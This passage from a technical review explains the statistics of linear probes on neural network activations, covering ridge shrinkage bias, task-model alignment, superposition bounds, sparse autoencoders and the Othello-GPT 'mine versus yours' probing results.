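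### The cost of a smaller penalty

Lowering λ reduces this bias but raises the variance. Suppose that each label contains a random error with variance σ². From Hastie's expression for the variance of the weights, each direction adds

(σ²/n) · (share kept)²

to the prediction error. Without a penalty, every direction adds σ²/n, however little the activations vary along it. For the direction with variance 0.01, the trade-off is as follows.

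| Penalty per example | Share kept | Relative squared bias | Variance, in units of σ²/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 83% | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 91% | 0.8% | 0.83 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

Lowering the penalty adds little variance along any one direction when n is large. But a layer may have thousands of weak directions, and the added variance accumulates across all of them, including those unrelated to the target. With 4,096 weak directions and ten times as many examples, lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the total variance from less than 0.1 percent of σ² to more than 8 percent.

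The bias that ridge regression adds is small when the target lies along strong directions, but it can be 83 percent when the target lies along weak ones. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes this bias as small, which is accurate only in the first case.

For a single direction, the combined error from bias and variance is smallest when λ = σ²/θᵢ². A target with a power of 1 has θ = 1 if it lies along the first direction of the example and θ = 10 if it lies along the second, so the best penalty is a hundred times smaller in the second case. Ridge regression, however, uses the same λ for all directions. In Hastie's Bayesian interpretation, a single λ is ideal if the true weights θᵢ all come from the same normal distribution centered on zero. The target's power in each direction is then, on average, proportional to the variance of the activations in that direction. Using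 a single λ therefore builds in the assumption that targets lie mostly along strong directions. Cross-validation can find the best overall λ, but it can't correct this assumption.

### Fewer labels than activations

So far, n has been much larger than the number of activations, but many probes have fewer labels than weights. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula that covers this case too. Kernel regression is ridge regression on a fixed set of features, which may be infinite, so a ridge probe on a frozen representation is a special case. With the terms grouped into bias and variance, the formula is

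error = (B + γσ²) / (1 − γ)

B = Σᵢ ηᵢθᵢ² · (κ / (nηᵢ + κ))²

The error is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the true target on new inputs, averaged over possible training sets. As before, n is the number of labels, ηᵢ the variance of direction i, θᵢ the target's weight on it and σ² the variance of the label errors. B is the squared bias. The remaining two symbols come from

κ = λ + κ Σᵢ ηᵢ / (nηᵢ + κ)

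γ = (1/n) Σᵢ (nηᵢ / (nηᵢ + κ))²

Here κ is an effective penalty. It appears on both sides of its equation, so it usually has to be found numerically. The quantity γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the fit depends on the particular training set. As γ approaches 1, the variance grows without limit.

Averaged over training sets, the probe keeps the share nηᵢ/(nηᵢ + κ) of each component (the paper writes P for n). This is the factor from the simpler calculation with κ in place of λ, and κ is at least λ. When labels are scarce, removing the penalty doesn't remove shrinkage bias. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations of equal variance η, and the researcher has 1,000 labels and uses a vanishingly small penalty. Then κ = 3,096η, and the probe keeps on average 1,000/4,096, or 24 percent, of the target. The bias remains because many weight vectors fit the 1,000 labels exactly, and ridge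 regression with a vanishing penalty selects the shortest of them.

The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, and treats sums of many features as Gaussian. The formula strictly holds only in the limit of many examples, but in the paper's experiments it also predicted average errors well for small samples. Canatar, Feather and colleagues tested the formula on frozen activations in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023). They used ridge regression to predict recordings of neurons in four visual areas of the brain from 516 layers of 32 vision networks. The predicted errors matched the measured ones with an R² of 0.97 in the two areas with recordings for 3,200 images and about 0.9 in the two areas with recordings for 135.

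### Task-model alignment

In the formula, directions with large ηᵢ need fewer labels than directions with small ηᵢ. A probe's learning curve therefore depends on where the target's power lies. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan summarise this with the cumulative power, the share of the target's power in the ρ strongest directions:

C(ρ) = Σᵢ≤ρ ηᵢθᵢ² / Σᵢ ηᵢθᵢ²

They call this measure of compatibility between target and features task-model alignment. In the example with two directions, C(1) is 1 if the target lies along the first direction, 0 if it lies along the second and 0.5 if its power is split equally between them. When two targets are compared on the same representation with error-free labels, the one whose C is higher at every ρ has a lower relative error for any number of labels. Comparing two representations for the same target requires their variances as well as their C curves.

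They illustrated the effect on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits by comparing the task of telling 0 from 1 with that of telling 8 from 9. They used the features of a neural tangent kernel, which describes how an extremely wide two-layer network learns. The variances along successive directions were very similar in the two tasks, so they could not explain a difference in difficulty. But C rose faster for 0 against 1 than for 8 against 9, and the error also fell faster. The learning curves predicted by the formula closely matched averages over 50 trials.

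The two tasks use different images, so the rule about C does not strictly apply, and the paper calls its explanation heuristic. A comparison of MNIST with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, used another kernel and also found similar variances but very different C curves.

Benchmark labels may also be unusually favourable. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) uses artificial targets because the labels of classical datasets tend to be well behaved. It finds that the error can depend strongly on the target even when the kernel matrix is the same, and it links overfitting to the weakest directions, where noise dominates. Researchers who probe for unusual properties therefore cannot assume that their labels will be as well aligned as digit labels.

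### When the activations cannot express part of the target

If the target is not linear in the activations, the best linear readout leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every activation. Let A be the variance of this remainder. In a finite sample, the remainder correlates with some activations by chance, and the probe fits these accidental correlations just as it fits label errors. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the error becomes

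error = (B + γ(σ² + A)) / (1 − γ) + A

The remainder therefore adds to the error both as approximation bias and as noise. Careful labelling removes only σ², so a probe trained on perfect labels can still behave as if the labels were noisy.

More data can then make the probe worse. Suppose that a layer has 800 independent activations of equal variance and that the target has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is inexpressible. The labels contain no errors. The formula gives these values:

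| Labels | Error without a penalty | Error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 720 | 2.08 | 0.54 |
| 880 | 2.20 | 0.48 |
| 1,600 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 8,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Always guessing the mean would give an error of 1. Near 800 labels, the unpenalised probe has just enough weights to fit every label exactly, including the remainder, but only if those weights are very large. With many more labels, the accidental correlations average out and the error approaches 0.2. Researchers call this rise and fall double descent. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan observed it in a simulation with a very small penalty and no label errors, where the kernel could use only 800 of the 960 inputs that determined the target.

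A suitable penalty removes the peak. When all directions have equal variance, the best penalty is λ = (σ² + A)/θ² for any number of labels, which equals 200 here if each activation has a variance of 1. A rising learning curve is therefore a sign that the penalty is too small, and it doesn't prove that the labels contain mistakes.

### Rescaling the activations

Rescaling the activations, like other invertible linear changes of coordinates, leaves approximation bias unchanged, but it alters shrinkage bias. In the two-direction example, multiplying the second direction by 10 raises its variance from 0.01 to 1 and reduces the relative squared bias for a target along it from 83 percent to 0.8 percent, with the same network, labels and penalty.

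Scaling all activations by the same factor matters less than scaling them unequally, because cross-validation can compensate with a different λ. Unequal scaling changes which targets the probe can learn from few labels. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that the ridge regression fit depends on how the inputs are scaled, and calls standardising them first a convention. For a probe, the choice of scaling affects the result as much as the choice of λ does.

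The network's own scaling gives little guidance, since networks with equal outputs can have differently scaled activations. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports an experiment on images of digits in which the variances along the principal directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. With a penalty per example of 0.1, a ridge probe would keep 13 percent of a target along the weakest of these directions and 99.7 percent along the strongest. Whitening, which rotates the activations to uncorrelated directions and gives each a variance of 1, would make both figures 91 percent.

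Standardising is a weaker step because it gives each activation a variance of 1 but leaves the correlations between them. For example, if two standardised activations have a correlation of 0.99, the direction in which they move together has a variance of 1.99, and the direction in which they differ has a variance of only 0.01. If the target depends on their difference, the probe again loses 91 percent of that signal at a penalty of 0.1.

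Holstege and colleagues compared whitening, standardising and no preprocessing on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They fitted logistic probes to the final layer of a ResNet-50 and measured accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. Whitening gave an accuracy 13.5 percentage points higher than no preprocessing and 23.6 points higher than standardising, so standardising was worse than no preprocessing. The unwhitened probes relied on high-variance directions, which apparently encoded the background.

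The benefit of whitening depends on the data, and it made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Whitening also amplifies directions with almost no variance, which may be mostly noise, so Holstege and colleagues used a corrected estimate of the covariance matrix. In the Bayesian reading, whitening replaces the assumption that targets tend to lie along strong directions with the assumption that they are equally likely to lie along any direction. This is a disadvantage if the target does lie along a few strong directions. With 1,000 labels and 4,096 whitened directions, a probe keeps at most 24 percent of any target on average, while on the original activations it could keep nearly all of a target that lies along strong directions.

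In practice, researchers often standardise activations and choose λ by cross-validation. The ridge probes in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026), for example, use standardised activations and a λ chosen from ten values between 10⁻⁶ and 1,000, separately for every training run and checkpoint. This is a reasonable way to get a good prediction from each checkpoint, but a rise in R² between two checkpoints could mean that the target has moved to stronger directions, even if the best linear readout was equally good at both.

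### How training changes alignment

Training a network can move a target towards stronger directions, and recent theory describes how this begins. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, study a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on a single direction of the input. They take one large gradient step on the first layer, then fit the second layer by ridge regression. After the step, the features behave approximately like those of an untrained network whose inputs have been stretched along the target's direction. Features aligned with the target therefore gain variance, more so with larger steps. Besides rescaling features, the step mixes the leading directions with a quadratic function of the target's direction. The result requires the target to have some linear trend along that direction.

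Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, removed the nonlinear functions. Each layer of their network is a linear map of the input, so training can't make a new target linearly decodable, and any improvement must come from less shrinkage or less variance. In the limit of very wide layers, one gradient step adds variance along a single direction that aligns with the target. The added variance grows with depth. For the same step size, it is 5 times as large in the second layer as in the first, and 14 times as large in the third.

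A ridge probe on these features makes the same predictions as one on the original inputs, multiplied by a constant of at least 1. The step partly undoes the shrinkage, which lowers the bias, but it also amplifies noise, which raises the variance. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the order of the predictions, so in this model R² can improve while AUROC stays the same. The lower bias outweighs the added variance only if the inputs vary strongly along some direction and the target has enough of its signal there. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or the strong direction is irrelevant to the target, no combination of step size and penalty beats a well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs.

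Training changes the variances as well as the alignment, so C alone can't show whether a target has become easier to learn. C also doesn't account for label noise, which determines how many directions are worth fitting. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) proposes a measure for comparing the same target before and after training, based on the point where bias and variance balance for a given noise level.

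Both one-step theories cover the target the network is trained on, but researchers usually probe for something else. In Bhandarkar and Hanin's model, the added variance lies along one direction, so it would not help a probe recover a property unrelated to the training target. Real training may help with other properties too. Canatar, Feather and colleagues found that trained vision networks predicted the brain recordings better than untrained ones because of better alignment, although no network had been trained on those recordings.

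## Theory and simulation: more features than dimensions

A linear probe can have a large approximation bias even when the network stores the target in a simple form, as one term of a sum. This happens in superposition, when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers expect superposition in language models because text involves far more concepts than a layer has dimensions.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which others often treat as the same claim. Linear representation means that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of feature vectors. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can read each feature's value back from that sum, which linear representation does not guarantee.

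### Representation vectors and probe vectors

Let z₁ to zₘ be the values of m features of an input, such as whether a text mentions a cat. Under linear representation, the d activations of the layer are

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ = Az

where aᵢ is the representation vector of feature i and the matrix A has these vectors as its columns. A linear probe for feature i has weights of its own, the probe vector bᵢ, and its reading is

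bᵢ · h = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ)

The reading is exact if bᵢ · aᵢ is 1 and all the other products are 0. Garg and colleagues call bᵢ · aⱼ the interference of feature j with the probe for feature i. Positive interference raises the reading when feature j is present, and negative interference lowers it.

They illustrate this with two features in two dimensions, "cat" with the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" with (0.6, 0.8). If the probe for "cat" uses the feature's own vector, (1, 0), its reading is z_cat + 0.6 z_happy, so a happy text without a cat scores 0.6. The probe vector (1, −0.75) removes the interference, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, and its reading is exactly z_cat. To avoid interference, a probe vector therefore has to be perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features, but it doesn't have to be parallel to that of its own feature.

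A feature's probe vector can even be almost perpendicular to its representation vector. Garg and colleagues show this by adding one large shared vector to every representation vector and a second large shared vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe vector. All representation vectors then point in nearly the same direction, and so do all probe vectors, yet the probes still work. This construction requires long vectors. If all vectors have a length of about 1 and the permitted error is small, each probe vector must nearly coincide with its representation vector.

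The distinction affects the choice of probe. For a yes-or-no feature that is independent of the others, the difference of class means is exactly the representation vector, so a difference-of-means probe picks up all the interference. Least squares instead finds weights that cancel as much of it as possible. Cancelling requires longer weight vectors (1.25 instead of 1 in the example), so a ridge penalty reduces the cancellation.

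With a third feature in the same plane, no set of probes can recover all three exactly. In general, the matrix of products bᵢ · aⱼ has rank at most d, but exact recovery requires it to equal the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. Probes can recover features in superposition only if small errors are acceptable or few features are active at once.

### How many dimensions decoding needs

Suppose that at most k of the m features are nonzero on any input and that their values lie between −1 and 1. A decoder should recover every feature to within an error ε on every such input. The number of dimensions this takes depends on the decoder:

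| Decoder | Order of the number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear | at least (k²/log k) log(m/k); k² log m is enough |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Among all feature values that would produce the observed activations, the decoder picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a suitable matrix A, these are exactly the true values. The linear bounds are the main result of Garg and colleagues. With either decoder, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling k, the number of features that can be active at once, roughly doubles the dimensions needed for a nonlinear decoder and roughly quadruples them for a linear one.

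The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses each representation vector as its own probe vector and chooses the entries at random, each +1/√d or −1/√d. Every vector then has length 1, and the interference between two features is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, its absolute value exceeds μ with probability at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of features, so some choice of signs keeps all interference below μ once d is larger than 4 ln m / μ². At most k features contribute to the error of a reading, so the error is less than kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε and gives d = 4k² ln m / ε².

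The lower bound must hold for every choice of vectors. The matrix of products bᵢ · aⱼ has entries close to 1 on its diagonal and a rank of at most d. A theorem of Alon (2003) shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, some pair of features must therefore interfere by more than ε/k. A single pair causes little error, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every subset of m/(4k + 1) features and find an interfering pair in each. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough such pairs for at least one probe to receive large interference from 2k other features. At least k of these shift the probe's reading in the same direction. On an input where exactly k of those features are active, the reading is wrong by more than ε.

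Adding an intercept and then applying a standard activation function does not help. These steps preserve the order of the readings, and the paper proves the same lower bound for the easier task of separating "yes" from "no" with a threshold.

### A million features, 100 of them active

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. Nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000. This suggests that a typical layer, with 4,096 dimensions, could hold all these features but that linear probes could not read them.

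These numbers come from setting every unknown constant to 1 and ignoring ε, so they could be wrong by a large factor. In the paper's simulations, nonlinear recovery took about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives, which would be 1,840 here. Nobody has measured the constant for linear decoding. The random construction in the proof would need 2.2 million dimensions for an error of 0.5, more than the million needed to give each feature its own dimension. The lower bound for numerical values applies only if ε is greater than √5 · k^1.5 / √m. That threshold is 2.24 in this example, so the bound covers only errors larger than the features themselves. The version for yes-or-no features requires only that k be less than √m, which holds here.

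The bounds also concern the worst case, since they cover the particular 100 features that interfere most with a given probe. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead how often linear decoding fails for one fixed combination of active features when their directions are random. The interference terms then have random signs and mostly cancel, so their total grows like √k instead of k. Without noise, all m readings are within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

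d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For the million features, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives 15,300 dimensions.

A single probe needs even fewer. In 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features with random directions and values of 1 add interference with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. If 100 in every million inputs have the feature, a probe with a threshold of 0.7 would detect about 97 of them and give about 4 false alarms.

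The same probe has an R² of only 0.4 percent. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the matrix that turns true values into the best linear predictions is a projection of rank d. Its m diagonal entries are the features' R² values, and they sum to d, so the average R² is d/m. R² is low because the interference affects every input, whereas the feature is present in only one input in 10,000. Superposition can therefore make a linear probe's numerical predictions poor even when the probe detects a rare feature very well.

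Real features are also correlated, which can make interference useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a 10,000-word vocabulary. The networks gave "December" and "Christmas" similar directions, so the presence of one word raised the reading for the other, usually correctly. If all the variation in the features lies within d dimensions, linear decoding is exact however many features there are. But such a readout depends on features appearing in their usual combinations. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", a phrase that would require a model to separate Christmas from December.

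### Simulations with new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated new combinations of features. Each input had k active features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compressed all the features into a smaller number of activations. The label was whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. In training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list, and features from the second half appeared only when feature 1 was absent. In the test, feature 1 was always active and appeared only with features from the second half.

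This split confounds the training data, because every training example with a feature from the second half has a negative label. With at least as many dimensions as features, a linear probe could ignore the confound and read feature 1 exactly. In superposition, it can't isolate feature 1, so it can reduce its training error by giving negative weight to features from the second half, and those weights cause errors in the test.

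The paper compares linear probes with sparse autoencoders and sparse coding. A sparse autoencoder is a small network whose encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder then adds up the corresponding directions to reconstruct the activations. These directions form its dictionary, and it learns them without labels. Sparse coding also uses a dictionary D but has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the feature values z that minimise

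½‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

by making repeated small corrections. The dictionary can be learned from data. In a simulation, the researcher can also supply the true one, which the paper calls the oracle. A logistic classifier then predicts the label from the feature values that each method recovers.

With the oracle dictionary, sparse coding labelled about 97 percent of the new combinations correctly at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the activations still contained the information that the other methods failed to extract. With up to 500 features, sparse coding with a learned dictionary labelled 92 percent correctly and the linear probe 83 percent. In another experiment, with 100 features in 47 dimensions, the figures were 88 and 68 percent. The sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probe in that experiment, even with up to 100,000 training examples.

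Sparse coding lost this advantage when there were many features. With 10,000 features, it learned such a poor dictionary that the recovered values had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true ones, and the linear probe made better predictions. The simulations therefore show that a better decoder exists, but nobody yet knows how to find it at the scale of a language model.

To find out why the autoencoders failed, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoders with the per-input search but kept the dictionaries. The correlation with the true features remained between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding with its own dictionary. They conclude that the dictionaries were the main problem. One type of autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of features per input, learned good directions with 100 features but not with 5,000.

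In the conference abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the encoder and report that the per-input search helped substantially even with an autoencoder's dictionary. The revised paper reverses this explanation, but its appendix still describes some gains from replacing the encoder, so the cause of the failure is less certain than the failure.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders on language models

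The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers compare methods by how well they predict labels. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used eight text-classification datasets, with tasks such as identifying a person's occupation from a biography. The average accuracies were as follows.

| Model | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse coding with a learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
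| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding scored 0.17 percentage points higher than the linear probe in each model. In Pythia-70M, this difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the linear probe's score. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding scored higher on six of the eight datasets. These experiments could not reveal the failure seen in the simulations, because the test texts resembled the training texts and no public benchmark has a training set that excludes known combinations of concepts. They show that superposition lowers a linear probe's score only slightly on ordinary classification tasks.

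Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 binary classification datasets and activations from Gemma-2-9B. Their autoencoder probes used up to 128 of the features that differed most between the two classes. They expected these probes to do best under difficult conditions, because a short list of meaningful features should be hard to overfit.

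The main test imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the best on validation data and then measures it on test data. The standard toolkit contained logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour method, small neural networks and two other methods. Under normal conditions, the practitioner would have picked autoencoder probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the toolkit slightly lowered the average test score. They also gave no meaningful improvement with few labels or unbalanced classes. With deliberately corrupted labels, validation data would mislead the practitioner, so the probes were compared directly with logistic regression and again gave no meaningful improvement. On eight datasets with altered test inputs, such as translated prompts, logistic regression usually generalised better than the autoencoder probes.

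The two papers agree that current sparse autoencoders offer no consistent advantage over linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues see this as evidence that current autoencoders have shortcomings, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that better dictionaries would let sparse decoding outperform both current autoencoders and linear probes. The simulations support that argument, but the gain measured on real models is so far a fraction of a percentage point. A logistic probe therefore remains the sensible default when the target is known and labels are available.

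Some studies have reported better results for autoencoders, partly because they used weaker baselines. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies, including one that compared autoencoder classifiers with probes on the last token only. When Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes combine information from all tokens too, the autoencoders' apparent advantage shrank. According to the survey, this cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also used different models, data and classifiers.

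Larger dictionaries may be more reliable than their critics assume. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders of increasing size on two text-embedding models. About 70 percent of the features in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features. However, stable features are not necessarily the ones the model uses or the ones that best predict a new label.

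### Refitting the probe near each input

In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fit a new linear classifier, or head, on the frozen representation for each test input. They use only the training examples with the most similar activations, which in one experiment meant the 50 nearest. This method avoids learning a dictionary.

Similar inputs should share most of their active features, so a local head should have to separate only a few of them. In a test with a sparse autoencoder trained on representations of photographs, about 180 features were active somewhere in a typical neighbourhood, but local heads that used only about 40 of them were as accurate as heads fitted to the full reconstructed activations.

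Their theory assumes that neighbours in activation space also have similar features, that a few features explain the target in each neighbourhood and that the local fit finds such a solution. The squared error is then at most of the order of

σ² k log(m/k) / q

where q is the number of neighbours and σ² measures the noise in their labels. The layer needs only on the order of k log m dimensions, without the k² of worst-case linear decoding. For comparison, they construct a case in which a single global head has an average error of 1 − d/m, the same share that the best linear readouts leave unexplained for uncorrelated features. Their case is artificial, because the target is always 1 and the head has no intercept. An ordinary probe would fit it perfectly.

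Local refitting reduces the nonlinear part of approximation bias, because a curve is nearly straight over a short range. In the earlier example of the target h² with h between −1 and 1, replacing the single flat line with separate lines over ranges a tenth as wide reduces the mean squared error by a factor of 10,000. A refitted head, like any other probe on the same activations, cannot restore information the representation has lost. Refitting also raises variance, since each head is fitted to few labels. If the training data lack a combination of features, none of the neighbours will contain it.

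Local heads raised accuracy modestly, from 78.3 to 79.4 percent on ImageNet and from 98.6 to 99.0 percent on the MNIST digits. The gain shrank as the models grew, which fits the theory because larger layers need less superposition. However, more accurate models also have less room for improvement. Local heads can perform poorly outside their local region. Ten randomly chosen heads from the MNIST experiment averaged only 36 percent accuracy on the whole test set. The method therefore improves predictions but doesn't produce a single direction that a researcher could interpret as the network's representation of the target.

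## Experiments on models whose variables are known

Networks trained on games and small synthetic tasks lie between simulations, where the researcher decides how the activations encode each feature, and language models, where nobody knows the full list of features. Training determines how these networks encode their variables, but a short program can compute the true value of every variable, so mislabelled data cannot explain a probe's failure.

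### A transformer trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must enclose at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so its current colour depends on much of the game's history.

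In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and 512 activations per token, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names one of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc, and the network learns to predict the next move. It is given no information about the board, the rules or the disc colours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the training set left out every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

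Li and colleagues then fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong for at least 20.4 percent of squares in every layer. On a network with random weights, the best linear probe was wrong for 26.7 percent, so training the network had apparently helped linear probes very little. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer was wrong for only 1.7 percent of squares in the best layer of the trained network, but for at least 25.4 percent in the random one. Its accuracy therefore depended on what the network had learned, and not just on the probe's own ability to compute the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

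### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" one move later. The accuracies in the last layer were as follows.

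| Predictor | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 74.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.3% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.5% |
| Most likely colour for each square and move number | – | 61.8% |
| Linear probe on a random network | – | 34.5% |

The linear probes for black and white stayed near 75 percent accuracy in almost every layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023) found the same contrast in a network they trained themselves. Their probes for "black" and "white" were 74.9 to 75.8 percent accurate, while those for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8 percent in the first layer to 99.5 percent in the last. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the result to variants of Othello with altered rules and to networks trained on a mixture of games, although probes on the mixed networks were less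 accurate.

The explanation is a product of two variables. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then

c = m · t

The turn changes after almost every move, so t is +1 about half the time, whatever the value of m. A linear probe cannot recover the product of two such variables, as in the earlier example with two ±1 activations. When Black is to move, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe trained only on those positions would read the colour almost perfectly. Positions with White to move need the opposite weights, so the two sets of weights cancel when the probe is trained on all positions. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, so it succeeds with either labelling.

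Many of the attention heads, which copy information between tokens, follow the same alternation, attending only to every second move and so collecting the moves of one player. In the network of Hazineh and colleagues, nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers did this.

### Why the failed probes score 75 percent

An accuracy of 75 percent sounds like partial knowledge of the colours, but most of it comes from the empty squares. After n moves, 60 − n of the 64 squares are empty. Averaged over a game, this is 30/64, or 47 percent. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc would have an accuracy of

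0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.73

Empty squares are easy to recognise because a square never becomes empty again after a player has used it. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9 percent accuracy after the first attention step. A probe with 75 percent overall accuracy therefore gets only about 53 percent of the colours right. The best linear probe of Li and colleagues, at 79.6 percent overall, would get about 62 percent of them right.

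Colours are also partly predictable without knowing the flips. Garg retested the released network, comparing linear probes with a predictor that is given who placed each disc and when, but never simulates a change of colour. For black and white, the predictor was right for 80 percent of squares and the linear probe for 74.5 percent. For mine and yours, the same kind of predictor reached 81 percent and the linear probe 98.6 percent. The second comparison is good evidence that the network computes the flips, because the probe closed 92 percent of the gap between the predictor and a perfect score.

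The random-network baseline in the table is much less informative. Its accuracy of 34.5 percent is worse than always answering "empty", which suggests that the probe was badly fitted. Linear probes on the random network of Li and colleagues were right for more than 71 percent of squares, so that network is a more demanding comparison.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues edited the network's activations to test whether it uses the board to choose moves. For one occupied square in a partial game, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to the opposite colour. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the network's N highest-scoring moves should be exactly those. They counted each illegal move in the top N and each legal move missing from it as an error.

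Nanda and colleagues ran the same test with a much simpler edit. They added the linear probe's "mine" direction for a square to the activations in every layer, to turn the opponent's disc on that square into the player's own. The averages over 1,000 cases were as follows.

| Edit | Errors without editing | Linear edit | Gradient edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
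| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

So a single added vector worked at least as well as the nonlinear method. Li and colleagues also edited the network into positions that no legal game can reach. For these positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so an edit can work even if the position never appeared in training.

However, the effect depends on the layer edited and the stage of the game. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that predictions changed mainly with edits made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no apparent effect, even though the probes there were 99.5 percent accurate. The board could also be decoded from single-layer networks, which played legal moves about 95 percent of the time or more, but editing it did not influence their moves. In these cases, a linear probe reads a board that the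 network apparently does not use.

The board doesn't fully explain the large network's moves either. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network also has simpler rules for a nearly full board, where most empty squares are legal moves. Edits still worked at that stage, lowering the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

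### Choosing the target

Li and colleagues correctly found that linear probes failed on the target they chose, but they drew too broad a conclusion about the network. A failed linear probe may only mean that the researcher chose different variables from the ones the network represents. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron for the square of a distance. A linear probe on this neuron recovers the squared distance exactly but the distance only approximately. Whether the representation counts as linear therefore depends on which quantity the researcher considers natural.

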